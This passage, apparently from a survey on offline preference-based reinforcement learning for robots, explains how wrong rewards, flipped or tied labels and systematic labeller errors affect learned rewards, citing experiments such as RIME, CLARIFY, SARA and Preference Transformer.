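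A non-zero constant reward can work better than copying the recorded actions if some attempts end early. Suppose every step earns 1, and the hopping robot stays up for 1,000 steps in one recording and falls after 200 in another. The longer attempt collects more reward, so its actions tend to get more weight, and the constant in effect rewards not falling. The constant is still arbitrary because the zero point is missing; it happens to encourage the right behaviour here, but a negative constant would favour falling.

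### The survival instinct

Some policies trained on wrong rewards do better than the recordings, which copying can't explain. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained a hopping robot with an algorithm called ATAC on three kinds of wrong reward: zero, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The policies often scored well above both the recorded behaviour and a cloned policy, and sometimes beat policies trained on the true reward.

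Li and colleagues trace this to two causes. The first is pessimism. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, given a wrong reward $\tilde r$, approximately solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi; \tilde r) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that the discount factor is 0.99, and that reversing the sign of the reward gives −0.5 for every step the robot stays up. Staying up forever is then worth $-0.5/(1-0.99) = -50$. If the recordings stop when the robot falls, a pessimistic algorithm assigns the lowest possible reward, −1, to every step after the fall, for a total of −100. The robot therefore stays up even though every step is punished. The authors call this tendency to remain where there is data the *survival instinct*.

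The example only works if the data don't mark a fall as the end of the attempt. Algorithms normally assign zero future value after such an ending, and since 0 is better than −50, the robot would do best to fall. Li's team removed these final transitions from the hopping and walking datasets before training on wrong rewards, so their results don't show that the same robustness would hold on the unaltered data.

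The second cause is what they call *positive data bias*, which means that the policies that can stay within the data are also good. Expert recordings have this bias because the only way to stay within them is to follow the expert. Mediocre recordings can have it too, if bad attempts end early. In a small grid world, the team cut off recordings when they touched lava but let those that reached the goal continue. Cloning the data failed because a cloned policy takes recorded actions regardless of where they eventually lead. A pessimistic learner solved the task with each of the three wrong rewards.

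The main theorem requires both causes and recordings that cover the best policy. The learned policy is then close to the best one and rarely leaves the recorded states. For safety alone, it is enough that all recorded states are safe and that some safe policy can stay within them.

The team tested this by training about 16,000 policies with five algorithms:

- On locomotion datasets where longer attempts had higher scores, ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, generally did well with wrong rewards. Implicit Q-learning was less reliable, and conservative Q-learning failed almost completely on the walking robot.
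- On the running robot, every recording has 1,000 steps, so length reveals nothing. Wrong rewards mostly gave results no better than copying.
- On the varied "medium-replay" data for the hopping and walking robots, wrong rewards generally did worse than true ones, because there were good and bad ways of staying within the data.
- On 15 Meta-World manipulation tasks, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally matched or beat cloning. But cloning was itself strong, and on many tasks it beat offline learning with the true reward.

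The third result seems to contradict the constant-reward test, where hopper-medium-replay showed no degradation. The rerun with conservative Q-learning largely resolves the contradiction by showing that rewards matter on that dataset when the algorithm can use them.

### Forgiving training, uninformative tests

The survival instinct mostly helps a lab that just wants a working robot. If operators stop recording whenever a plate is about to break, a robot trained pessimistically on the remaining data should avoid breaking plates even if some labels are wrong. Li's team tested a similar approach on a safety benchmark. They deleted every recorded step that violated a safety constraint and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The results, which they describe as preliminary, were comparable to those of the best specialised safety method for each task, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle.

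However, the same effect makes it harder to change a robot's behaviour with labels. The team warns that data can also be biased against what the user wants, and that relabelling can't easily correct this. If operators cut off every placement that took longer than ten seconds, a robot that stays within the data will hurry. People who prefer careful placements then have to overcome that bias in the recordings. If careful and careless placements are both well represented, the survival instinct doesn't favour the careful ones, so the choice between them depends on the labels.

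This effect is a serious problem for research on reward learning. Choi and colleagues note that most papers on offline preferences have tested their methods on D4RL. In Yuan's experiments, for example, crowd labels did about as well as scripted ones on locomotion with implicit Q-learning. This could mean that the crowd labels were as good as the scripted ones, or that neither mattered much. The scripted labels did far better with a different algorithm, so the labels mattered at least there. A run with constant rewards would have shown how much of each score the labels could explain.

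### Controls for a preference experiment

Each of these controls rules out a different explanation for a good score:

| Control | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| True reward | A low score means the learner can't use even perfect rewards on this data |
| Zero or constant reward | A high score means the task needs no information about what is good |
| Random reward at each step | A high score means the learner succeeds despite meaningless differences |
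| Reversed reward | A high score means the direction of the preferences doesn't matter |
| Plain imitation | A high score means copying is enough |

If attempts can end early, a study needs both a positive and a negative constant, since they encourage opposite behaviour. It also has to treat the ends of attempts the same way in every run.

These controls change the rewards directly, so they bypass the step that learns from comparisons. A preference study should also replace each label with a coin toss and run its whole method on the random labels. Methods that train a policy directly on preferences have no reward to set to zero, so changing the labels is the natural equivalent. In the Bradley-Terry model, swapping the winner and loser in every pair reverses the sign of the best-fitting reward, so reversing the labels needs no separate theory.

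*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested reversed labels in live training. A vision-language model compares images of a robot's progress, and the method turns its preferences into a score $\Phi(s)$ for each state. Training then adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the true reward at each step. These additions cancel over an attempt, apart from its start and end, so they don't change which policy is best. Even with every label wrong, the method still learned the task, because the robot could explore and still received the true reward. Eventual success in such a system is therefore no evidence of good labels, although faster learning might be.

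There are two ways to summarise the runs on wrong rewards. Shin's measure uses the best score without useful rewards, so it detects whether any trivial reward would be enough. Li's team divides the best possible score by the drop from that score under the worst of three wrong rewards. If the best possible score is 100 and the worst wrong reward gives 80, the estimated bias is $100/20 = 5$; if it gives 20, the estimate is 1.25. A dataset on which a constant reward works but a reversed reward fails has a low bias by Li's measure, even though it is a poor test of reward learning, so Shin's measure is safer for choosing benchmarks.

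In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained policies with true and zero rewards on all 12 of their D4RL tasks. They also compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, each with a budget of 60 queries. The reward models differed clearly in how well they predicted new labels, but the policies trained on them had similar average scores, at or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. This suggests that all five reward models were good enough on tasks where the zero reward does much worse, but it is not evidence about reward learning on tasks where the zero reward does equally well. An average over all 12 tasks mixes the two cases, so the results for each task are more informative.

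Another approach is to score the reward model itself. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* reports the correlation between learned and true rewards over the whole dataset, as well as the policy's score. This correlation shows whether the reward model learned anything from the labels, even if the policy would have scored as well without them. But a model with a high correlation on the recordings can still be wrong elsewhere, as Tien's spinning robot arm demonstrated. The correlation is also only meaningful if the labels are supposed to follow the true reward.

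### Datasets that make labels matter

Choi's group built datasets specifically to avoid the problem. For eight Meta-World tasks, they saved everything a simulated robot did while it was learning online, and stopped when it succeeded about half the time (in practice, between 32% and 78%). The recordings therefore contain failures and partial successes as well as good attempts. The group then ran implicit Q-learning with the true reward and three wrong ones. Averaged over the eight tasks, the success rates were:

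| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| True | 86% |
| Zero | 10% |
| Random | 9% |
| Reversed | 0.3% |

Li's team had found that wrong rewards could work well on Meta-World, but its recordings came from a competent scripted controller, with and without added noise. Both teams used implicit Q-learning, and in Li's experiments the algorithm's success fell only gradually as the rewards got worse, so the recordings probably explain much of the difference between the two teams' results. Using a familiar benchmark therefore does not guarantee that the labels affect the result.

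These controls make weak results easy to spot. On a task where the robot sweeps an object into a hole, a standard reward model trained on 500 labels gave 24.8% success and a zero reward gave 24.7%, so the labels contributed essentially nothing. On a lever-pulling task, the same method reached 51%, compared with 1% for a zero reward and 98% for the true reward, so it closed about half the gap between them. DPPO averaged only 15% over the eight tasks.

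Some of this failure was due to too little training rather than to the labels. When Choi's group trained the standard reward model for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300, success on the sweeping task rose to 36%.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced APPO, uses Choi's datasets because policies can't learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL mainly on recordings of an exploring agent, which contain few good attempts to copy. On two walking-robot tasks, they also combined the same pre-trained features with either true rewards or rewards from a Bradley-Terry model. The learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and policies based on them scored much lower than those based on true rewards, so a poor reward model does affect results on these recordings.

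Using one set of recordings for several conflicting tasks tests even more directly whether the labels matter. Shin's cart-and-pole recordings were all equally long, so their length carried no information. The cart learned to spin the pole anticlockwise with one set of preferences and clockwise with another, using the same recordings, and clockwise spinning rose from 71 steps per attempt to 128. Neither copying nor a constant reward can produce both results, so the difference has to come from the labels.

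On a real arm, these controls take robot time because every extra policy needs its own trials. The peeling experiment did include such a comparison. With the same recordings, fine-tuning worked on potatoes only when the rewards were detailed, so the detail in the human judgements must have mattered.

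## Random errors: flipped labels and near-ties

The coin-toss control makes every label meaningless, but in a real dataset only some labels are wrong. A *random error* is a mistake that more judgements of the same pair would average out. If someone presses the wrong key and marks a smashed plate as better than a gentle placement, nine more judgements will almost certainly produce a correct majority. More judgements wouldn't help if every labeller made the same mistake, for instance because the camera hid the damage.

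Random errors take several forms:

- With a *constant flip rate*, every answer has the same chance of coming out reversed, however different the clips are.
- In a *lapse of attention*, a person answers without having watched. Half of these answers are right by luck, so lapses on 20% of pairs do as much damage as a 10% flip rate. Lapses probably also cluster, for example at the end of a long session.
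- *Near-tie errors* become more common as two clips become more alike.
- A *forced choice* happens when two clips seem equal but the person has to pick one. The pick is a coin toss, yet the dataset stores it as a real preference.

### Teachers that make mistakes on purpose

*B-Pref* makes some of these errors exact with a family of scripted teachers. Each one prefers the first clip with probability

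$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left(R_\gamma(\sigma^1) - R_\gamma(\sigma^2)\right)}}, \qquad R_\gamma(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\beta$ sets how consistently the teacher follows the true reward $r$, and a $\gamma$ below 1 gives the end of a clip more weight than the beginning.

| Teacher | Rule |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
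| Stochastic | Uses the formula with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Picks like the oracle, then reverses 10% of its answers |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are low |
| Myopic | Picks the higher total with $\gamma = 0.9$ |

The stochastic teacher picks the worse clip 45% of the time when two totals differ by 0.2, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The mistake teacher is wrong on 10% of pairs in both cases. For the equal and skip teachers, the threshold is a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length. The myopic teacher makes no random errors, because it always gives the same answer for the same pair.

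The stochastic teacher chooses almost at random between near-equal clips, but it also gets some clearer pairs wrong. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, built a teacher that chooses at random only on near-ties, when the returns of the two full attempts differ by less than a set fraction (10% to 30%) of the recent average return. On all other pairs it picks the clip with the higher total reward.

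### What flips do to the learned reward

Suppose that 90% of people would truly prefer clip A to clip B, and that 20% of all labels come out reversed. The share of labels that favour A is then

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds. The true gap is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$, but the labels imply $\ln(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$. In general, a flip rate of $\epsilon$ turns a true share $p$ into

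$$\tilde p = \epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)\,p$$

As long as $\epsilon$ is below one half, the better clip still wins most of the labels. The order survives and the scale shrinks.

Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones, so they can change which policy scores best, whereas shrinking every gap by the same factor would not. With 20% flips, no clip can win more than 80% of the labels, so no gap measured directly can exceed $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Suppose a clattering placement is truly 1 point worse than a gentle one, and a smashed plate is 8 points worse. A robot that always clatters loses 1 point per plate, while a robot that is gentle but smashes every fifth plate loses an average of 1.6. If people compare both kinds of clip with gentle placements, the estimated gaps are about 0.57 and 1.39. The clattering robot then appears to lose 0.57 per plate and the smashing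 robot only 0.28, so training favours the smashing robot even though the ranking of the three outcomes is unchanged.

Flip rates that vary between kinds of pair also distort these trade-offs. Speed is easier to see on video than gentleness, so labellers might flip 5% of their answers about speed and 35% of those about gentleness. If 90% of people truly favour the better clip in both cases, the labels imply a gap of 1.82 for speed and 0.49 for gentleness. The robot would then give up a lot of gentleness for a little speed, though people care about both equally.

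This arithmetic assumes enough labels for the observed shares to settle near their expected values. If only five pairs show a hasty release, and every labeller dislikes it, 20% flips leave a 6% chance that most of the five labels favour it. At 40% flips the chance is 32%. Flips at rate $\epsilon$ reduce the average signal per label to $1 - 2\epsilon$ of its full strength, so for close pairs the number of labels needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. This is about 3 times as many labels at 20% flips, 6 times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%.

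### Why a fixed dataset makes errors harder to remove

In live training, people keep giving new answers that can outweigh old mistakes, but a lab with a fixed dataset can't ask anyone to judge a doubtful pair again.

It also tends to have few labels, and a large network can fit 100 of them perfectly, including 20 wrong ones. Once the network has memorised the errors, they no longer average out. Training the reward model for longer helped Choi's group, but their scripted labels were correct. With flipped labels, the model may mostly fit the errors during the extra training. A lab can hold back some labels to decide when to stop, but these contain errors too. If 20% are flipped, a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would agree with only 80% of them.

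A lab can make these errors more common by choosing pairs on which its reward models disagree, because disagreement tends to be higher on near-ties. In the S-EPOA work, Mu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that disagreement rises as the true returns of two clips get closer. For example, suppose two models' estimates of the gap are off by 1 in opposite directions. If the true gap is 0, they give the first clip a 27% and a 73% chance of winning. If the true gap is 4, they give it 95% and 99%. The proof assumes that the models are equally uncertain about every clip, which real models are not, but measurements also suggest that disagreement favours near-ties. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a teacher that declines to answer when two clips are too close. Averaged over four tasks, the teacher could answer 21% of the pairs selected by Shin's disagreement rule,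 against 43% for a plain reward model that apparently used random pairs.

Hard pairs can still be useful. In *B-Pref*, selecting pairs by uncertainty for a four-legged robot drew more ties from the equal teacher but still led to higher returns. That teacher could report a tie, whereas the S-EPOA teacher had to choose at random, and methods that selected pairs by disagreement then became unstable and sometimes failed. A dataset may therefore contain a large share of random labels if its pairs were selected by disagreement and annotators could not report ties.

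### Repeated labels and a known flip rate

Labelling new pairs is usually a better use of money than asking several people about each pair and taking the majority answer. If 20% of answers on clear pairs are flipped, taking the majority of three reduces the error rate on those pairs to about 10%, but 300 answers then cover only 100 pairs. By the rough rule above, those 100 pairs are as informative as about 63 clean labels, while 300 pairs with one answer each are as informative as 108.

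Repeating a small sample is still worthwhile because it lets a lab estimate the flip rate. If one person judges the same clear pairs twice, the two answers will differ on a share $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ of them, or 32% when $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The lab can then train the reward model on $\tilde p$ instead of $p$. With this correction, a 74% share of labels implies a true share of $(0.74 - 0.2)/0.6 = 90\%$, and the gap returns to 2.20.

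Christiano's assumption of 10% random answers is a correction of this kind, with $\epsilon = 0.05$. The correction also limits the damage from single mistakes. If the reward model puts one clip ahead by 5 points and a label contradicts it, the ordinary loss has a slope of 0.99 and the corrected loss has a slope of 0.11. If the label is right, though, the correction slows useful learning. A single overall error rate also can't fix the example with speed and gentleness, where the rates differ.

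### Ties and label smoothing

When two clips are almost equally good, letting people call a tie gives more useful information than forcing a nearly random choice. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested this in live training with PEBBLE, comparing the oracle, which always picks the better clip, with the equal teacher, which can call a tie. Ties raised the score from 877 to 931 on a walking robot and from 620 to 743 on a four-legged one, and success at hammering rose from 37% to 53%. The results varied widely between runs, especially for hammering, but it is still striking that ties did better than answers that were always correct. A strict label on two nearly equal clips keeps pushing their predicted scores apart, and a tie stops that.

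*Label smoothing* replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05. This keeps the reward model from becoming too confident, but it treats right and wrong labels alike. It also further shrinks the reward gap, which flipped labels have already made too small. If 74% of labels favour A, smoothing lowers the average label to 0.716 and the gap from 1.05 to 0.92. The gains in *B-Pref* were marginal, and Cheng's team found almost none when 30% of labels were flipped.

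### Filtering out surprising labels

RIME, the method from Cheng and colleagues, relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A wrong label should therefore have a high loss early on. At each training step, RIME sorts the labels by their loss under the current reward model:

1. It trains on the labels whose loss is below a lower threshold.
2. It reverses any label whose loss is above 6.9, which means that the reward model gave that answer a probability below 0.1%.
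3. It ignores the labels in between.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. If no correct label has a loss above $\rho$, the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A wrong label then has a loss of at least

$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

For $\rho = 0.1$ this is 2.35, which leaves a wide gap between the losses of correct and incorrect labels. RIME adds a margin that depends on how much the losses vary and shrinks during training.

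Filtering out high-loss labels doesn't work for near-ties. If the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, correct and wrong labels both have a loss of 0.69. Filtering can also remove the most valuable labels. If the reward model has learned to score dropped plates 3 points above gentle placements, a label that correctly prefers the gentle placement has a loss of 3.05 and looks like an error.

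Cheng's team tested several remedies using PEBBLE with 30% of the labels flipped. The first two columns are scores out of 1,000, and the others are success rates.

| Remedy | Walking robot | Four-legged robot | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Dropping the highest losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

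Filtering clearly helps here, but the runs used between 1,000 labels for the walking robot and 80,000 for the hammer, far more than most human datasets contain. When the team kept the number of labels constant and raised the flip rate from 10% to 30%, RIME's score fell from 909 to 493 on the walking robot, and its success rate at pressing the button fell from 99.9% to 39%. Doubling the labels raised these to 741 and 80%. All of these runs used live training, with new labels arriving throughout.

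### Asking about clearer pairs

CLARIFY tries to avoid ambiguous pairs in the first place. An encoder turns each clip into a list of numbers, and training shapes the distances $d$ between these lists in two ways. It pulls two clips together if the person couldn't choose between them and pushes them apart if the person could. It also takes two answered pairs at a time, with winners $w, w'$ and losers $l, l'$, and minimises

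$$d(w, w') + d(l, l') - d(w, l') - d(w', l)$$

so that winners gather in one region and losers in another. The second loss gets far more out of a small dataset, since 100 answers form 4,950 such combinations. When choosing new questions, CLARIFY favours pairs at distances where people have usually been able to decide. Among the pairs that pass this test, it picks those with the most disagreement.

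On seven Meta-World tasks with the teacher that declines to judge close pairs, CLARIFY averaged 58% success, compared with 46% for Shin's disagreement method, 37% for LiRE and 25% for a plain reward model. The 25% figure is doubtful because the plain model's score on the dial-turning task is 14% in the main results but 57% in a later test, and 57% is also the disagreement method's main result on that task. Choosing only the most clearly different pairs lowered success at sweeping from 68% to 49%, which Mu and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among the questions.

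A fully offline learner can't do most of this, because that requires someone to answer the new questions. It could still train the encoder on stored answers if the dataset recorded which pairs people couldn't decide.

### Similarity to the preferred clips

SARA, the method from *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, works with fixed labels. It splits up the pairs, putting all the winners in one set and all the losers in another. A neural network learns to summarise random halves of each set so that summaries of winners resemble one another and differ from summaries of losers. The reward for a new stretch of behaviour is its similarity to the summary of all the winners. Because the sets are large, a single mislabelled clip has little influence on the summary.

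Splitting the pairs into winners and losers loses information. A clattering placement is labelled a winner if it was compared with a smashed plate, and a gentle placement is labelled a loser if it was compared with an even gentler one. With enough random pairs, good clips still win more often than bad ones.

The SARA team reversed some of the human labels for four locomotion datasets and two datasets of a simulated kitchen arm. These flips added to any errors the labellers had already made. The table shows average scores over the six datasets.

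| Labels reversed | Preference Transformer | The same, dropping the highest losses | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

The third column is a direct test of loss filtering on a fixed dataset. Filtering slightly reduces performance when the labels are good and improves it by three or four points when many are wrong, a much smaller benefit than in live training.

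SARA's stable policy scores at 20% flips are weak evidence of robustness, because a policy can score well on these D4RL datasets without learning anything from its labels. Policies trained on the true reward averaged only 76.2. On one walking dataset with 40% flips, the Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.14 with the true ones, yet its policy scored 94. The flips did damage SARA's rewards, whose average correlation with the true ones fell from 0.49 to 0.37 between 0% and 20% flips. The correlations are still better evidence for SARA than the scores are, because SARA's were higher than the Preference Transformer's on all six datasets at every flip rate.

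Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on recordings of an exploring agent, a harder test of the labels. They report that its score on the four-legged robot declined gradually as the noise rate rose to 20%. The average apparently stayed above 631, the best rival's score without noise, so FB-PbRL lost no more than about a quarter of its original 847. On the walking robot, performance was stable until the rate reached 20%. This noise was milder than flipping alone, because each corrupted preference became either a reversed label or a tie. If the two were equally likely, 20% noise would shift the average label about as much as flipping 15% of the labels.

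### Guarantees against arbitrary corruption

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study the worst case when someone can arbitrarily alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a fixed dataset, including the recordings. They train the reward model with a method similar to loss filtering. They fit the model, keep the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of pairs that it fits best, refit on those, and repeat until the fit stops improving. They then use a pessimistic offline learner that tolerates corruption to find the policy.

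Wrong labels can do more harm to the policy when the dataset has gaps in its coverage. If the compared clips differ in every direction the features can describe, the possible loss grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Under weaker coverage conditions, it grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For 1% corruption, these three factors are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by terms that grow with task length and the number of features.

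These bounds don't shrink to zero as the dataset grows, because the number of altered pairs grows with it. Random flips do less harm because enough of them cancel out. The guarantees also assume that rewards and movements are linear in known features, and that the lab knows $\varepsilon$.

### How often people get it wrong

Almost all of the results so far come from artificial errors, most of them added at a constant rate, but human error rates vary with the pair being compared. In the S-EPOA experiments, people's answers matched a written reward less often as the returns of two clips became more similar. In the CLARIFY experiments, people were also less accurate on closer pairs and skipped them more often.

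The measured error rates vary enormously:

| Task | Labels that contradict the written reward |
|---|---|
| Walking, pairs chosen by CLARIFY | 13% |
| Walking, pairs chosen by disagreement | 33% |
| Backflips, five students new to robotics | Nearly 40% |
| Pen-turning, two datasets | 55% and 60% |

These figures mix slips with differences of opinion about what good behaviour is, so they don't measure repeatability. Agreement between labellers would be more informative. The SARA paper cites a disagreement rate of about 25%, but that comes from work on language models. If two labellers share the same standard and all their disagreements are random, a 25% rate implies that each flips about 15% of their answers. To measure repeatability for robot clips, the lab would have to ask its own labellers the same questions twice.

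Tests with human answers are few and small. On the walking task, CLARIFY's policies scored 421 over three runs with 100 answers each, compared with 266 for the disagreement method's policies. RIME learned to perform several backflips in a row from 100 answers given by the students who labelled backflips, and it did much better than PEBBLE.

The backflip result is hard to explain if the errors were random flips. At a 40% flip rate, 100 labels would be about as informative as four clean ones, and RIME struggled in simulation with 500 labels at a 30% flip rate. More likely, many of the students' "errors" were near-ties or reasonable disagreements with the written reward. Yang's team treats the contradictions in the pen labels as noise too, and points out that methods also do badly on the four-legged robot when artificial noise approaches 50%. But random flips could hardly push the contradiction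 rate much above 50%, so a rate of 60% looks more like people judging by their own criterion.

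## Systematic errors: when labels follow a different criterion

Extra judgements of the same pair correct one labeller's slip, but not a *systematic* error, which every labeller shares. They only make the reward model more confident in that error. Most of the pen-turning labels contradicted the benchmark's reward, which looks like a systematic error.

Errors in a learned reward often come from the formula that converts labels into rewards, even when the labels are right. The standard Bradley-Terry reward model assumes that people add up the reward in each clip, count every moment equally and all share one idea of what earns reward. If someone judges clips differently, even their careful and consistent answers can produce the wrong reward.

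### Moments that decide a comparison

A person comparing two clips of a plate placement may forget most of the carrying and remember the clatter at the end. Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues designed with such judgements in mind, replaces the sum of rewards with a weighted sum:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\sum_t w^1_t \hat r^1_t}}{e^{\sum_t w^1_t \hat r^1_t} + e^{\sum_t w^2_t \hat r^2_t}}$$

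One network produces both the reward $\hat r_t$, which depends on the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$, which depends on the whole clip. Its last layer scores how relevant each step is to every other step, and $w_t$ is the average relevance of step $t$, so the weights in a clip add up to 1.

Suppose a four-step clip shows a smooth carry and then a clatter, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −2. A second clip is mediocre throughout, with a reward of 0.2 at each step. The totals are 1 and 0.8, so under the standard formula a person is slightly more likely to prefer the first clip. If the clatter has a weight of 0.7 and the other steps 0.1 each, the weighted sums are −1.1 and 0.2, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the second clip is 79%.

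However, the policy learner receives only $\hat r_t$ for each step, not the weights, so in this example it would add up the same totals of 1 and 0.8 and favour the clatter again. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in policy learning to future work.

The dependence on history also appeared in a separate experiment with live training, in which a hopping robot learned double backflips from 300 human answers. A reward model that received only the current step failed, presumably because a single step doesn't show how many times the robot has already turned over.

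The main experiments used fixed recordings and implicit Q-learning, with eight runs per task. The table compares Preference Transformer (PT) with a standard reward model on labels from people and from a scripted teacher.

| Tasks | True reward | Standard, script | PT, script | Standard, people | PT, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.8 | 26.3 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
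| Robot arm | 78.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

With human labels on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, Preference Transformer more than doubles the standard model's score. But most of that lead also appears with labels from a script that simply adds up rewards, so unequal weighting by people can't be the main reason for it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the history helps the network produce a more useful reward at each step.

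The locomotion results fit the theory better, since the two models are level on scripted labels and 21 points apart on human ones. But the size of this gap varies between studies. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PrefMMT*, found a gap of about 14 points on the same four datasets with 100 human labels each. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented both models and found a gap of 3 points. They note that details such as how the rewards are rescaled can matter a lot.

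Zhao's team also extended the idea by processing states and actions separately before combining them, so that the reward can depend on, for example, how much force the arm uses on a particular object. On AntMaze, this method scored 56.4, compared with 41.1 for Preference Transformer and 17.3 for a standard reward model. On four Meta-World tasks with new human labels, it averaged 73.1, compared with about 63 for each of the other two.

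### Where people and scripts part ways

Kim and colleagues also compared the human labels with a scripted teacher's answers to the same queries, and found disagreement rates they call "quite high" on all the tasks. In one AntMaze pair, the script picks the robot closer to the goal, although that robot has flipped onto its back. In a walking pair, the script does not account for a fall.

These disagreements are systematic, and some follow from the instructions. As with the walking robot, the written criteria for AntMaze rank a robot that is falling or heading away from the goal below the other robot in the pair, even if it is closer to the goal. Anyone who follows that rule will disagree with a script that measures distance, however many pairs they label.

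A method that does well with a scripted teacher may therefore do badly with people. As with the crowd labels, the final scores also favour whatever matches the written reward. On four tasks where another method's policy had scored higher than that of Zhao's team, the team's reward model still made predictions that correlated better with human answers on 50 new pairs per task.

### Judging the decision instead of the reward

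Suppose the arm is five steps from the rack and loses 1 point per step. In one clip it moves two steps towards the rack, and in another two steps away. Both clips score −2, so the standard formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, yet almost anyone would prefer the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far a clip departs from the best possible decisions. They call this departure *regret*. When actions have predictable results, it is

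$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that a perfect robot would still collect from state $s$. The starting state is worth −5. The first clip ends three steps from the rack, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The chance of preferring a clip is then a logistic function of the difference in regret, which gives the first clip a 98% chance of winning.

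The formula also handles clips that end too early. If a clip ends while a dropped plate is still in the air, the robot has not yet received a penalty, but $V^*$ at the end of the clip is already very low.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught paid online workers a delivery game on a grid. The van gained 50 dollars at its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount for every move. The workers played the game and then compared short routes. The team removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

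| Model of the answers | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

(The last column converts the loss back into a probability.)

Regret predicts the answers better than summed reward does, although neither model predicts single answers well. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the route that improved the van's prospects more. All the workers had learned the same reward, so differences in their values are unlikely to explain the result.

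When the team trained reward models on these answers, both formulas led to near-optimal driving with about 180 labels or more, and the regret formula succeeded more often with 18 to 90 labels. The summed-reward model relied on a second batch of pairs that the team had collected specifically to improve it, and without that batch it did worse than random driving.

The evidence from simulated robots is less favourable. In Zhao's tests with 100 human labels per task, Contrastive Preference Learning, whose loss is derived from the regret model, averaged only 28 on AntMaze and 38 on Meta-World, well below Preference Transformer's scores. But the team left out the method's usual pre-training, so the low scores don't show that the regret assumption is wrong.

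### When the learner mistakes regret for reward

Most existing datasets are used to train learners that assume labellers prefer the behaviour with the higher summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if the labellers were instead judging decisions, the learned "reward" is an estimate of the optimal advantage, which is the negative of regret at each step.

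This mistake can be harmless. In the plate example, a step towards the rack has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, so a policy that maximises their total makes no wrong moves, which is what the lab wanted. This may help explain why the summed-reward assumption often works in practice even though it describes people poorly.

It becomes harmful if the zero point, which the comparisons don't determine, is wrong. Each step of hovering is wasted, so its advantage is −1. If the learned values are all 1.2 too high, hovering earns 0.2 per step for as long as the attempt lasts, and the arm maximizes its reward by never putting the plate down.

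### What labellers have to know

To judge regret, a person has to know what the robot could have done instead. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this requires understanding all the environment's dynamics, and proposes a model between summed reward and regret. Knox and colleagues accept that their assumption holds less well when labellers have less expertise.

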